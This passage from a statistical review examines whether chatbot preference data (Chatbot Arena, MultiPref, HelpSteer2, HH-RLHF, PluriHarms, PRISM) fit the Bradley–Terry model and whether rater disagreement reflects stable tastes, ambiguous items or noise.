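On Fruit Snacks, at least ten people went against the majority every time, and on M&M's each side had at least 13 people who chose it consistently. These two questions alone give a statistic of at least 319, against a cut-off of about 81. Nine people consistently ranked the snacks in one order and six in the opposite order, far more than random error could explain.

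As with any repeated question, people may have remembered a random first answer and repeated it. The test would then find a difference in direction where there was none.

The cautious cut-off also makes small minorities easy to miss. Suppose two people always gave one answer to each of the 17 questions and everyone else always gave the other. The statistic would be 471, and the test would not reject. With three such people, the statistic would be 707.

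## Votes on Chatbot Arena: misfit of the Bradley–Terry model

In the snack experiment, 31 known people answered the same questions ten times each. Chatbot Arena has far more votes but much less structure. Visitors to the website, run by the company LMArena, type any prompt they like, read answers from two unnamed chatbots, and vote for one or call a tie. The site picks the two chatbots without regard to who is voting, and favours pairs that will make its scores more precise (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026, *Pluralistic Leaderboards*). It then fits a Bradley–Terry model with one score per chatbot and ranks the chatbots by score. Each pair's win rate is therefore an average over everyone who voted on that pair and everything they asked.

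Haghtalab and colleagues show what this averaging can hide with two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank six chatbots a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, ten different rankings are equally common. In both, each chatbot gets exactly 60% of the votes against any chatbot later in the list. But 40% of the first population put f at the top, while everyone in the second puts it fourth. As in the earlier 60–40 example, a single set of scores fits neither population. A test of fit could reject the Bradley–Terry model in either case, but it couldn't show whether the raters form two opposing camps.

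### Misfit across all pairs

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* tests whether one score per chatbot can fit a sample of 57,477 Arena comparisons. Dropping ties, and then pairs with fewer than 100 votes, left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. The paper splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, as in the earlier test for numerical margins. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in 2,000 datasets simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model (p = 0.008).

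The misfit is small. Allowing for chance, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin flip. The p-value also rises to 0.06 if each tie counts as half a win for each side. Differences between raters could cause a cyclic part of this size, but so could differences between prompts. A single figure for the whole dataset also doesn't show which pairs are responsible.

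### A multiplier for related chatbots

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked specifically for misfit between chatbots of the same family. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Based on its results against other chatbots, Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of votes, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that weren't ties.

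To measure this effect, they added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds of a over b = k × (s(a) − s(b))

When k is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. Pairs with a high k are described as more decisive, because their votes are more one-sided than the difference in scores implies.

The votes can't determine a separate k for every pair. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and a beats c 75% of the time, rather than the 69% that the Bradley–Terry model would predict from the first two pairs. If the scores of a, b and c are 0.81, 0.41 and 0, k is 1.35 for a against c and 1 for the other two pairs. If the scores are 1.10, 0.41 and 0, k is 0.59 for a against b and 1 for the other two pairs. Both versions fit the votes perfectly, so we can't tell whether raters are unusually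 decisive about a and c or unusually indecisive about a and b. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that when every pair has its own k, any scores that put each pair in the same order as the majority will fit.

Bakshi and colleagues avoided this problem by using information from outside the votes. They used public names and documentation to label each pair as two versions of one chatbot, two sizes from one generation, two generations from one lab, or unrelated. They fixed these labels before looking at any votes, so they couldn't pick out pairs that happened to look decisive. Unrelated pairs have a k of 1 by definition, which leaves three multipliers to estimate from 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million votes.

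| Relation | Example | Pairs | k, 2023–24 | 95% interval | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Two releases of GPT-4 | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same lab | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

The intervals come from resampling whole families of chatbots. Those for versions are wide because the 17 pairs belong to only 12 families. The joint likelihood-ratio statistic for the three multipliers is 177.6 on 3 degrees of freedom, above the 5% cut-off of 7.8.

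That statistic assumes independent votes and no other misfit, and the Pearson dispersion ratio of 1.71 shows that these assumptions are too optimistic. The ratio compares vote counts between pairs of chatbots, not between raters, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement between raters. The average pair has about 430 votes, so typical errors of two percentage points in the predicted win rates would be enough to produce a ratio this high. The ratio is only 1.13 in the 2025 data, but those pairs have roughly 90 votes each, and errors of the same size would give a ratio of about 1.14. The lower ratio therefore doesn't show that the model fits the newer votes better.

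Dependent votes can also raise the ratio, for example if one enthusiast votes on the same pair many times. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, simulated 54 evenly matched pairs with nine votes each and a correlation of 0.10 between votes on the same pair. That correlation makes the variance of the counts 1.8 times what it would be with independent votes, close to the figure for Arena. A standard test of whether all the options had equal scores gave a false alarm in 59% of samples instead of 5%.

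Bakshi and colleagues corrected for overdispersion by dividing their statistic by 1.71, which gives 104 (p < 10⁻²¹). In the 2025 data, which cover 53 newer chatbots, the statistic is 13.3, or 11.8 after correction (p = 0.008). The statistic grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, and the 2025 data have a thirteenth as many votes as the earlier data, so an equally strong effect would have given about 16. The multipliers for the two periods are consistent, but the 2025 data are too few to show that they are equal.

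### Direct votes and shared opponents

The multipliers depend on a model that estimates scores and k together, so Bakshi and colleagues also made a simpler comparison. If a beats c 70% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, the difference in log-odds implies that a should beat b 61% of the time. For each pair of chatbots with at least three shared opponents, they averaged this indirect prediction over those opponents and compared it with the direct votes between the two, so no vote counts towards both figures.

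For unrelated chatbots, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times the indirect ones, almost exactly as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The ratio was 1.28 for pairs of versions, 1.23 for pairs of sizes and 1.10 for pairs from the same lab. Related chatbots tend to have similar scores, which could affect the comparison, but the ratio for unrelated pairs was still between 0.98 and 1.00 when they were weighted to have the same score differences as related pairs.

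This agreement makes it unlikely that the joint fit created the effect. It also shows that the Bradley–Terry model works well for most of the leaderboard, since about 89% of Arena votes are between unrelated chatbots.

### Why the pattern doesn't prove that raters differ

Raters who disagree about something that related chatbots share would produce this pattern. Suppose half the raters like the tone of lab A's chatbots, which adds 1 to their log-odds of choosing lab A over another lab's chatbot, and half dislike it, which subtracts 1. Everyone finds lab A's new version better than its old one by 0.5 in log-odds, and apart from tone, the old version is as good as the other lab's chatbot. Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model.

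| Comparison | Raters who like the tone | Raters who dislike it | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version over outsider | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| New version over outsider | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| New version over old | 62% | 62% | 62% |

Tone cancels out when the two versions are compared directly, so everyone votes on the difference in quality. In votes against the outsider, disagreement about tone pulls the average towards an even split and makes the improvement look smaller. The log-odds from direct comparisons are 1.26 times those implied by the votes against the outsider, which happens to match the multiplier for size pairs.

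The win rates in the last column would be exactly the same if all raters were alike but each one's liking for the tone changed at random from one vote to the next.

This second case is a version of an old idea about similar options. Gérard Debreu, an economist, gave the example in 1960 of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener can compare them on the few details that differ, while choosing between either recording and a different piece is a matter of taste. In Thurstone's model, the random parts of a rater's judgement of two similar options are correlated, so they partly cancel in the comparison. If ρ is that correlation for related chatbots and ρ₀ the correlation for unrelated ones, then

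k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

If ρ₀ is zero, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The formula applies whether the shared part belongs to the rater or to the single vote. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these two explanations with their data.

Bakshi and colleagues also used four language models as judges, each comparing eight chatbots' answers to the same 200 prompts. They fitted each judge separately, so differences between judges couldn't affect the multipliers. For versions, the multipliers were still 1.15, 1.18, 1.33 and 1.49, and only the lowest had an interval that included 1. The results for sizes were mixed, with multipliers clearly above 1 for two judges. The effect therefore doesn't require disagreement between raters, though disagreement could still contribute to it on Arena.

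They also replaced the family labels with a measure of how similarly two chatbots word their answers. In the 2025 data, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity, and adding the family labels hardly improved the fit. In the 2024 data, the labels still added information. The effect of similarity fits both explanations, because a rater who dislikes flowery prose has less reason to object to one answer when the other is just as flowery.

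These results count against limited attention as the main cause. Under the theory in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, raters vote closer to 50–50 when a difference is hard to notice. Votes on near-copies should then be less decisive than votes on other pairs, but on Arena they are more decisive.

### Prompts, ties and timing

Bakshi and colleagues repeated their 2023–24 analysis in many ways to look for other causes.

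| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Same mix of prompts for all pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Code prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Ties modelled as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| New scores every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks after launch dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

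Differences between prompts are the hardest of these explanations to rule out. If one lab's chatbots are all good at poetry and bad at programming, pooling the two kinds of prompt has the same effect as pooling raters who like and dislike the lab's tone. Related chatbots tend to be strong on the same topics, so Bakshi and colleagues sorted the 2025 prompts into 20 topics and gave each chatbot a separate score for each topic. The multipliers rose instead of falling, to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. But a topic can contain very different prompts, and a finer check isn't possible because Arena has only one vote on each prompt.

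The language-model judges saw the same answers several times, so their votes can also be compared within each prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model's extension to three options, adding a near-copy of one answer shouldn't change the odds between the two original answers. When Bakshi and colleagues pooled the prompts, the near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it copied, and the log-odds between the originals shifted by 0.10. Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Differences between prompts probably explain part of the pooled shift.

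Votes between related chatbots are more often ties (44% for versions and 43% for sizes) than votes between unrelated ones (35%). Dropping ties could make the remaining votes look more decisive, since it removes the raters who saw little difference. A rough calculation suggests that this effect is too small to explain the estimate for versions. If raters call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below some threshold, raising the threshold until ties go from 35% to 44% makes the odds in the remaining votes only 7% to 9% steeper. If the threshold stays the same and raters instead perceive related answers with less noise, the same rise in ties comes with odds about 40% steeper, close to the estimate for versions. Raters with opposite tastes for different labs would also have more ties within a lab, so the ties don't favour either lower noise or opposite tastes as the explanation. The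 ties do make the multiplier for versions less certain than the other two, as the table shows.

Timing does not seem to explain the effect. It could have done so if Arena mostly compared a new chatbot with its predecessor soon after launch, when the mix of users and opponents was unusual. However, the multipliers barely change when the model allows each chatbot's score to vary from week to week, and unrelated chatbots that joined within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99.

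Arena chose its pairs adaptively, a problem that random assignment would avoid. MultiPref's pairs were assigned by design, and on that dataset Bakshi and colleagues estimated a k of 1.47 for size pairs and 1.11 for same-lab pairs. Both intervals are wide enough to include 1, because the dataset has only one size pair and two same-lab pairs.

### Transitivity and models with more parameters

Some misfit on Arena could also come from majority cycles. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, checked five sets of Arena win rates, covering text, images, vision, web search and an older collection of conversations. Each had a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other. Three of the five violated weak stochastic transitivity. In the vision data, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet,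 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five violated the stronger condition that any single set of scores implies.

These are raw win rates without significance tests, so they are weak evidence of real cycles. If three chatbots were exactly equal, their observed win rates would form a cycle in a quarter of samples and break the stronger condition in three quarters. In the image data, one cycle has majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%, and confirming the 51% majority alone would take about 15,000 votes. In the older collection, Gharat and colleagues required only one vote per pair.

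The Condorcet winners are more convincing because a winner has to beat every opponent. But a chatbot can do that even if 40% of raters rank it last, as in the example of two opposing camps.

If cycles were large, a model that allowed them should predict new votes better. Bakshi and colleagues tried one with four extra parameters per chatbot, as well as the covariance model that Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. The covariance model divides each difference in scores by a spread specific to the pair:

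log-odds of a over b = (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b) − 2σ(a,b))

Here μ is the average score, σ² is its variance, and σ(a,b) is the covariance between two chatbots' scores. A high covariance makes the denominator small, which has the same effect as a high k. With 129 chatbots there are 8,385 variances and covariances, so Ameli and colleagues describe them with a smaller number of factors. As with the Vienna students, different sets of covariances can fit the votes equally well.

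Neither of the more flexible models improved much on plain Bradley–Terry scores, which had an average prediction error (log loss) of about 1.05 per vote. They reduced the error by at most 0.0002 overall, and increased it on pairs left out of the fitting data. A correction based on family labels, with only six extra parameters, reduced the error by 0.00096 on a random sample of the 2023–24 votes, but 0.00091 of that came from better predictions of ties.

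The multipliers matter more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. For related chatbots, the plain scores gave log-odds about 9% too close to zero on held-out votes. The multipliers roughly halved this error but barely changed the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers on older votes and applied them to new chatbots, the multipliers tended to overcorrect, and the test couldn't establish any improvement in the predicted odds. A developer would do better to collect votes that compare the two versions directly. In simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points.

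### Linking votes to raters

Without links between a rater's votes, researchers have to guess what the groups of raters are. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated a population from the 2025 Arena data by treating each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of people with its own ranking. In some simulations, more than a fifth of these people preferred the same chatbot from outside the Bradley–Terry top five to all five chatbots in it. This shows what could happen if tastes followed prompt categories, but a real user may ask about several categories, such as code and recipes.

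A rater code would help distinguish the two versions of the example about tone. Two votes by the same person between the old version and the outsider will agree 61% of the time if liking for lab A's tone is a stable trait, and 50% of the time if it changes at random with each vote. About 130 raters with two such votes each, a tiny fraction of Arena's traffic, would give 80% power to detect the difference. The score test described earlier could combine votes on different pairs in the same way.

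At least some of the necessary data seem to exist, because Bakshi and colleagues calculated one set of intervals by resampling raters, which requires linking each rater's votes. But they don't report whether the same rater departs from the model in the same direction each time. The Arena data that Luo and Liu used have no codes for users, prompts or times.

Rater codes would also show whether some raters are just more consistent than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* includes data from 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A given difference changed the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. Raters who differ this much in sensitivity could produce misfit even if they agree about which answer is better.

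Arena's users write their own prompts, so raters would still judge different items even with codes. Comparing votes within a topic would reduce this problem but not remove it.

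## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: ambiguous items or different raters

Chatbot Arena has only one vote on each prompt. In the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2, several people judged the same two responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain why they disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the individual judgements behind both datasets and concluded that most of the disagreement comes from individual tastes, not from raters' mistakes. If it comes from ambiguous items instead, personalising the chatbot would mean fitting a model to noise.

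MultiPref's raters chose a response or called a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's raters gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one response's score from the other's and treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They counted an item as divided if its raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant.

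| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Raters in total | 189 | about 1,000 |
| Average items per rater | 225 | 75 |
| Divided items | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so it roughly equals the correlation between two raters' judgements of the same item.

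These figures show a lot of disagreement, but they don't show that raters have different tastes. If all raters were alike and each picked the better response 88% of the time, four of them would still split on 40% of items.

### Causes assigned by reading the items

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided items from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. An item can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

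| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

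Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new items from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The categories are therefore reasonably reliable descriptions of the items.

These examples are much weaker evidence about the raters. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. This example shows a difference in length, but not whether the people who chose the long answer usually like long answers or would choose it again tomorrow. The researchers also categorised only items that divided raters. Responses may differ in length just as often when raters agree, in which case length would explain little of the disagreement.

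The list also has no category for a careless vote, since "errors" means mistakes in the responses. Anyone using it to explain a split has to pick something about the prompt or the responses. The finding that taste is a more common cause than rater error is partly a result of this missing category.

Underspecified prompts are the clearest case where raters can disagree without being different types of rater. One HelpSteer2 prompt includes the instruction "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Each rater might pick either reading by chance and pick the other next time.

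### Reward models on divided items

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new items. One model, trained to predict average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, 0.86 apart when most called a tie, 1.22 apart when raters were divided, and 1.34 apart when there were significant preferences on both sides. A language model acting as judge picked a winner about as often on divided MultiPref items (74%) as on agreed ones (73%).

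Zhang and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a reward model should give similar scores to two responses that divide raters. Whether it is a failure depends on why the raters split. If identical raters each pick the better response 88% of the time, they will sometimes split by chance, and the next rater will still have an 88% chance of picking the better response. A reward model should then be as confident about items that split the raters as about items they agreed on.

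Some of the confidence comes from developers often training reward models on the majority choice instead of the individual votes. If 75% of raters prefer a response, it wins a majority of three votes 84% of the time, so a model trained on majorities learns a probability that is too high. On agreed MultiPref items, the Bradley–Terry model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when trained on majorities and 0.67 when trained on every vote.

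Zhang and colleagues also trained distributional reward models, which extend the method tested on HH-RLHF to several graded labels per item. In one version, the difference between two responses' rewards follows a normal distribution:

r(a) − r(b) ~ Normal( μ(a) − μ(b), σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b) )

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 in either direction counts as a slight preference, and a larger one counts as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to its share among the item's raters. The correlation ρ, which the original method left out, is higher when more raters call a tie.

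Graded labels provide information that binary votes lack. When the two means are equal, votes split evenly whatever the standard deviation of the difference, but the graded labels change. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of raters call a tie and almost none have a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 3, only 13% call a tie and 62% have a significant preference. The fixed cut-offs also give the rewards a definite scale, which single votes can't do.

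Another version, used only for HelpSteer2, predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive when scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

The test checked whether a model could tell items that strongly divided raters from items they agreed on. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random divided item as more divisive than a random agreed one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

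| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Original distributional preference learning | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved on the Bradley–Terry models by about 0.16 on both datasets. The mean-and-variance version also matched the ordinary models at predicting which response raters preferred, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref, compared with 53% for the original method.

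These results rule out the simplest noise explanation, that every item has the same 88% chance of a vote for the better response. If that were true, the text could not predict which items divide raters. But the models don't use rater codes, so a high predicted variance could still mean either an ambiguous item or lasting differences between raters.

### Four sources of variation

Separating these explanations means adding a fourth term, the rater-by-item interaction, to the item, rater and situational terms that Chew and colleagues used for label errors:

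judgement = average + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item interaction + error

The item effect is how strongly raters in general prefer one response. The rater effect is a person's tendency across all items, such as giving high scores. The interaction is a person's lasting reaction to a particular item, beyond what the item and rater effects predict. The error is whatever changes when the same person judges the same item again. Item ambiguity appears as a large error, not as an item effect.

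The terms that judgements share determine what an analyst can estimate. Two raters' judgements of the same item share only the item effect, so their covariance estimates the variance of that effect. One rater's judgements of two different items share only the rater effect. Two judgements of the same item by the same rater share every term except the error.

| Data | Can be separated | Remains mixed |
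|---|---|---|
| One anonymous vote per item | Nothing | All four |
| Several anonymous votes per item | Item | Rater, interaction and error |
| Several raters per item, with rater codes | Item and rater | Interaction and error |
| One rater per item, with codes and repeats | Rater and error | Item and interaction |
| Several raters per item, with codes and repeats | All four | Nothing |

A weighted kappa of 0.268 means that the item effect accounts for very roughly 27% of the variance in MultiPref judgements. The dispute over taste versus noise is about the other 73%.

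The variance estimates also depend on how the analyst codes the votes. The invented raters choose the longer response with probability 0.8 or 0.2. If the longer response appears first half the time and the analyst records whether each vote went to the first or second response, the rater effect has zero variance, the interaction 0.09 and the error 0.16. If the analyst instead records whether each vote went to the longer response, the 0.09 moves from the interaction to the rater effect. A small rater effect in votes for "response A" therefore shows only that raters have little position bias.

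When each rater judges each item once, the data contain only the sum of the rater-item interaction and the error, so moving variance from one to the other would leave every variance and covariance in the data the same. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, gives an example in which people rated language learners' responses. The variance was 0.871 for responses, 0.145 for raters, and 0.391 for the interaction and error together. Averaging over more raters removes the 0.391 if it is all error, but hides lasting disagreements if it is all interaction. Researchers would have to ask the same people again to find out which it is, unless the interaction follows a pattern across items, such as a preference for longer responses.

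Forcing raters to pick one answer complicates this further. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates the effect of this forced choice from rater error and from the answers a rater would consistently accept. MultiPref's tie option reduces the forced-choice effect.

### The same raters judge 720 HH-RLHF items twice

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) come closest to a repeat test on well-known alignment data in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 items from HH-RLHF, half from each part. Two people judged each item in two formats at different times. In one format they scored each response from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose between the responses or said they had no preference.

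| Comparison | Same answer | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, both scoring | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two raters, both choosing | 59% | 0.40 |
| One rater, scoring and then choosing or the reverse | 60% | 0.50 |

Raters agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other. If we treat kappa as a correlation, about 40% of the variance comes from the items, 10% from lasting differences between raters, and the other half from changes from one judgement to the next.

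The 10% is probably too low, because changing the format may have changed some answers. A fairer test would compare one rater's scores with another rater's choices, and their agreement would probably be below 0.40. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that lasting tastes cause most disagreement.

Strong disagreements also usually appeared in only one of the two formats. About 10% of items in the scoring format and 13% in the choice format had answers at least three points apart. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, compared with about 0.11 expected if they were unrelated. The same two people judged each item in both formats, so a lasting conflict between their tastes should usually have appeared in both.

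Dsouza and Kovatchev go too far in concluding that very few items are ambiguous in every format, because two judgements are a poor measure of an item's ambiguity. Two raters who are both unsure will often agree by chance, so an item that is ambiguous in both formats could easily show strong disagreement in only one.

### A change in the definition of error

Chew and colleagues estimated separate item and rater effects in the VariErr dataset. For each of 500 sentence pairs, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

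The researchers then defined an error in two ways. In one analysis, an answer counted as an error if it differed from the consensus, the label with the most approvals in the review. In the other, it counted as an error if the person who gave it later rejected it. The variances are on the log-odds scale.

| Definition of error | Item variance | Rater variance |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 |
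| Rejected by its own author | 0.00 | 1.41 |

The main source of variation switched from items to raters. Chew and colleagues take this, along with how the annotators judged each other's answers, as evidence of lasting differences in how people interpret sentences. But the two analyses measure different things. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own answers, while under the model the rate is about 21% for someone one standard deviation above average and 2% for someone one below. These people may agree on what the sentences mean but differ in how strict or careful they are.

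Four people are also too few to measure how much annotators vary. Even if the analyst knew each person's rejection rate exactly, a 95% interval for the variance would run from about a third to 14 times the estimate.

The study can't separate interaction from error either, because nobody labelled the same pair of sentences twice. The consensus model includes a variance of 0.05 between "trials", but these are two ways of coding the same answer. One coding compares only the label with the consensus, and the other also considers whether the explanation made sense.

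A third analysis addresses the question more directly. It used 7,710 decisions about whether an answer made sense, and included an effect for each combination of author and reviewer. The variance was 1.16 for reviewers, 0.94 for items, 0.02 for authors and 0.23 for the combinations. Shared interpretations could explain the 0.23, since people who share an interpretation would consistently accept each other's reasoning. However, in four of the 16 combinations people reviewed their own work, so part of the 0.23 may come from a tendency to approve one's own answers.

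### Removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Everyone rated every prompt once, so the design can separate item effects from rater effects, but not their interaction from error. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Recorded traits of the raters, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed combinations of traits. Adapting safety models to individual raters improved predictions. This shows that raters differ, but some of the improvement could come from people who simply give higher numbers.

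Ghafouri and colleagues used these ratings to argue that inconsistent raters distort the results. They report that removing such raters shifts average ratings by more than 13 points and, for 18.6% of prompts, reverses the majority judgement of whether the prompt is harmful.

Here, "inconsistent" refers to how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as child harm or privacy. The researchers divided each person's variance within a theme by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the measure doesn't show whether raters would change their answers to a repeated question.

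By this measure, a rater can look inconsistent for rating mild requests lower than severe ones on the same theme. One theme can contain both because a language model wrote the prompts in versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gave every prompt about children a rating of 100 would look perfectly consistent. Themes accounted for about half the variance in the measure and raters for only 11%, so it depends much more on the theme than on the rater.

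The size of the effect also needs correcting. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from all raters, the majority changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported figure seems to add these two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half changed the majority for 17 prompts, or 11%.

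Removing half the raters at random would also change some majorities. If the share of raters who call a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, removing a random half would reverse the majority on about six of the 150 prompts. The number would be higher here, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. The two halves differ by 13 points, so removing one shifts the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

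PluriHarms contains a few prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. 24% of raters scored two requests for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems more than 30 points apart, compared with 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. This looks more like item ambiguity than general carelessness, which should affect all the prompts. But the questions about executives had average ratings of only 6, which left little room for large differences. The two reactor prompts also had average ratings 15 points apart, so part of the difference between their scores was a shared reaction to the wording.

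### Predicting a rater's vote on new divided items

MultiPref already has enough judgements per person to test whether raters' lasting tastes cause the splits, without repeating any questions. If they do, a rater's past votes should help predict their vote on a new divided item. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

To test whether raters differ in their taste for length, the analyst would use half the items to estimate how often each rater picks the longer response, compared with other people who judged the same items. On each item in the other half where raters disagreed, the analyst would check whether those who chose the longer response had favored length more in the first half than those who chose the shorter one. Shuffling the votes among each item's raters gives the p-value. The shuffling keeps every split the same and breaks only the link between a rater's votes in the two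 halves, so the test works even if the data collectors didn't assign items at random.

Comparing raters within an item also avoids a problem with predicting one rater's vote from the other three. If the analyst has selected only items that split two against two, the other three votes determine the fourth, whatever the raters' tastes.

A rater who judged 225 items would have seen about 88 divided ones, or 44 in each half. Suppose raters' probabilities of choosing the longer response on these items have a standard deviation of only five percentage points. The correlation between a rater's two halves would be about 0.31, and 189 raters would give 99% power to detect it. In HelpSteer2, each rater has only about nine divided items in each half, but with 1,000 raters the power is about 75%. These figures ignore ties and assume that the responses always differ in length.

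If longer responses are usually better, differences in raters' care could produce a false positive here, as they could with the score test. The analyst should therefore also look at items where most people preferred the shorter response. Careful raters would tend to agree with the majority on those items, while raters who favor length would still choose the longer response.

A negative result would rule out only the tastes that the analyst tested. A rater's dislike of one particular joke may not show in any of their other votes, so finding such reactions still requires repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. At 8%, MultiPref would have needed about 3,400 judgements on top of its 42,000. That would be enough to estimate, to within about two percentage points, how often raters change their minds.

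## PRISM and Community Alignment: checking a reward model's errors by rater and group

Most public preference datasets leave out the rater IDs that show which votes came from the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment include them, along with traits such as age, education and country. An analyst can therefore fit one reward model to everyone's votes and check whose votes it predicts incorrectly.

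Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each participant to start six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four chatbots, drawn from 21, answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated chatbot.

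Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that sampling answers independently, as PRISM did, can hide disagreement. Chatbots answer everyday questions so similarly that, on average, only 15% of sets of four answers contained one expressing traditional values. When a set has no such answer, raters who want one can't vote for it, so no test on the votes can detect that preference. Asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method for most of its responses. Its raters picked the best of four, both for prompts they wrote themselves and for prompts fixed in advance.

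| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
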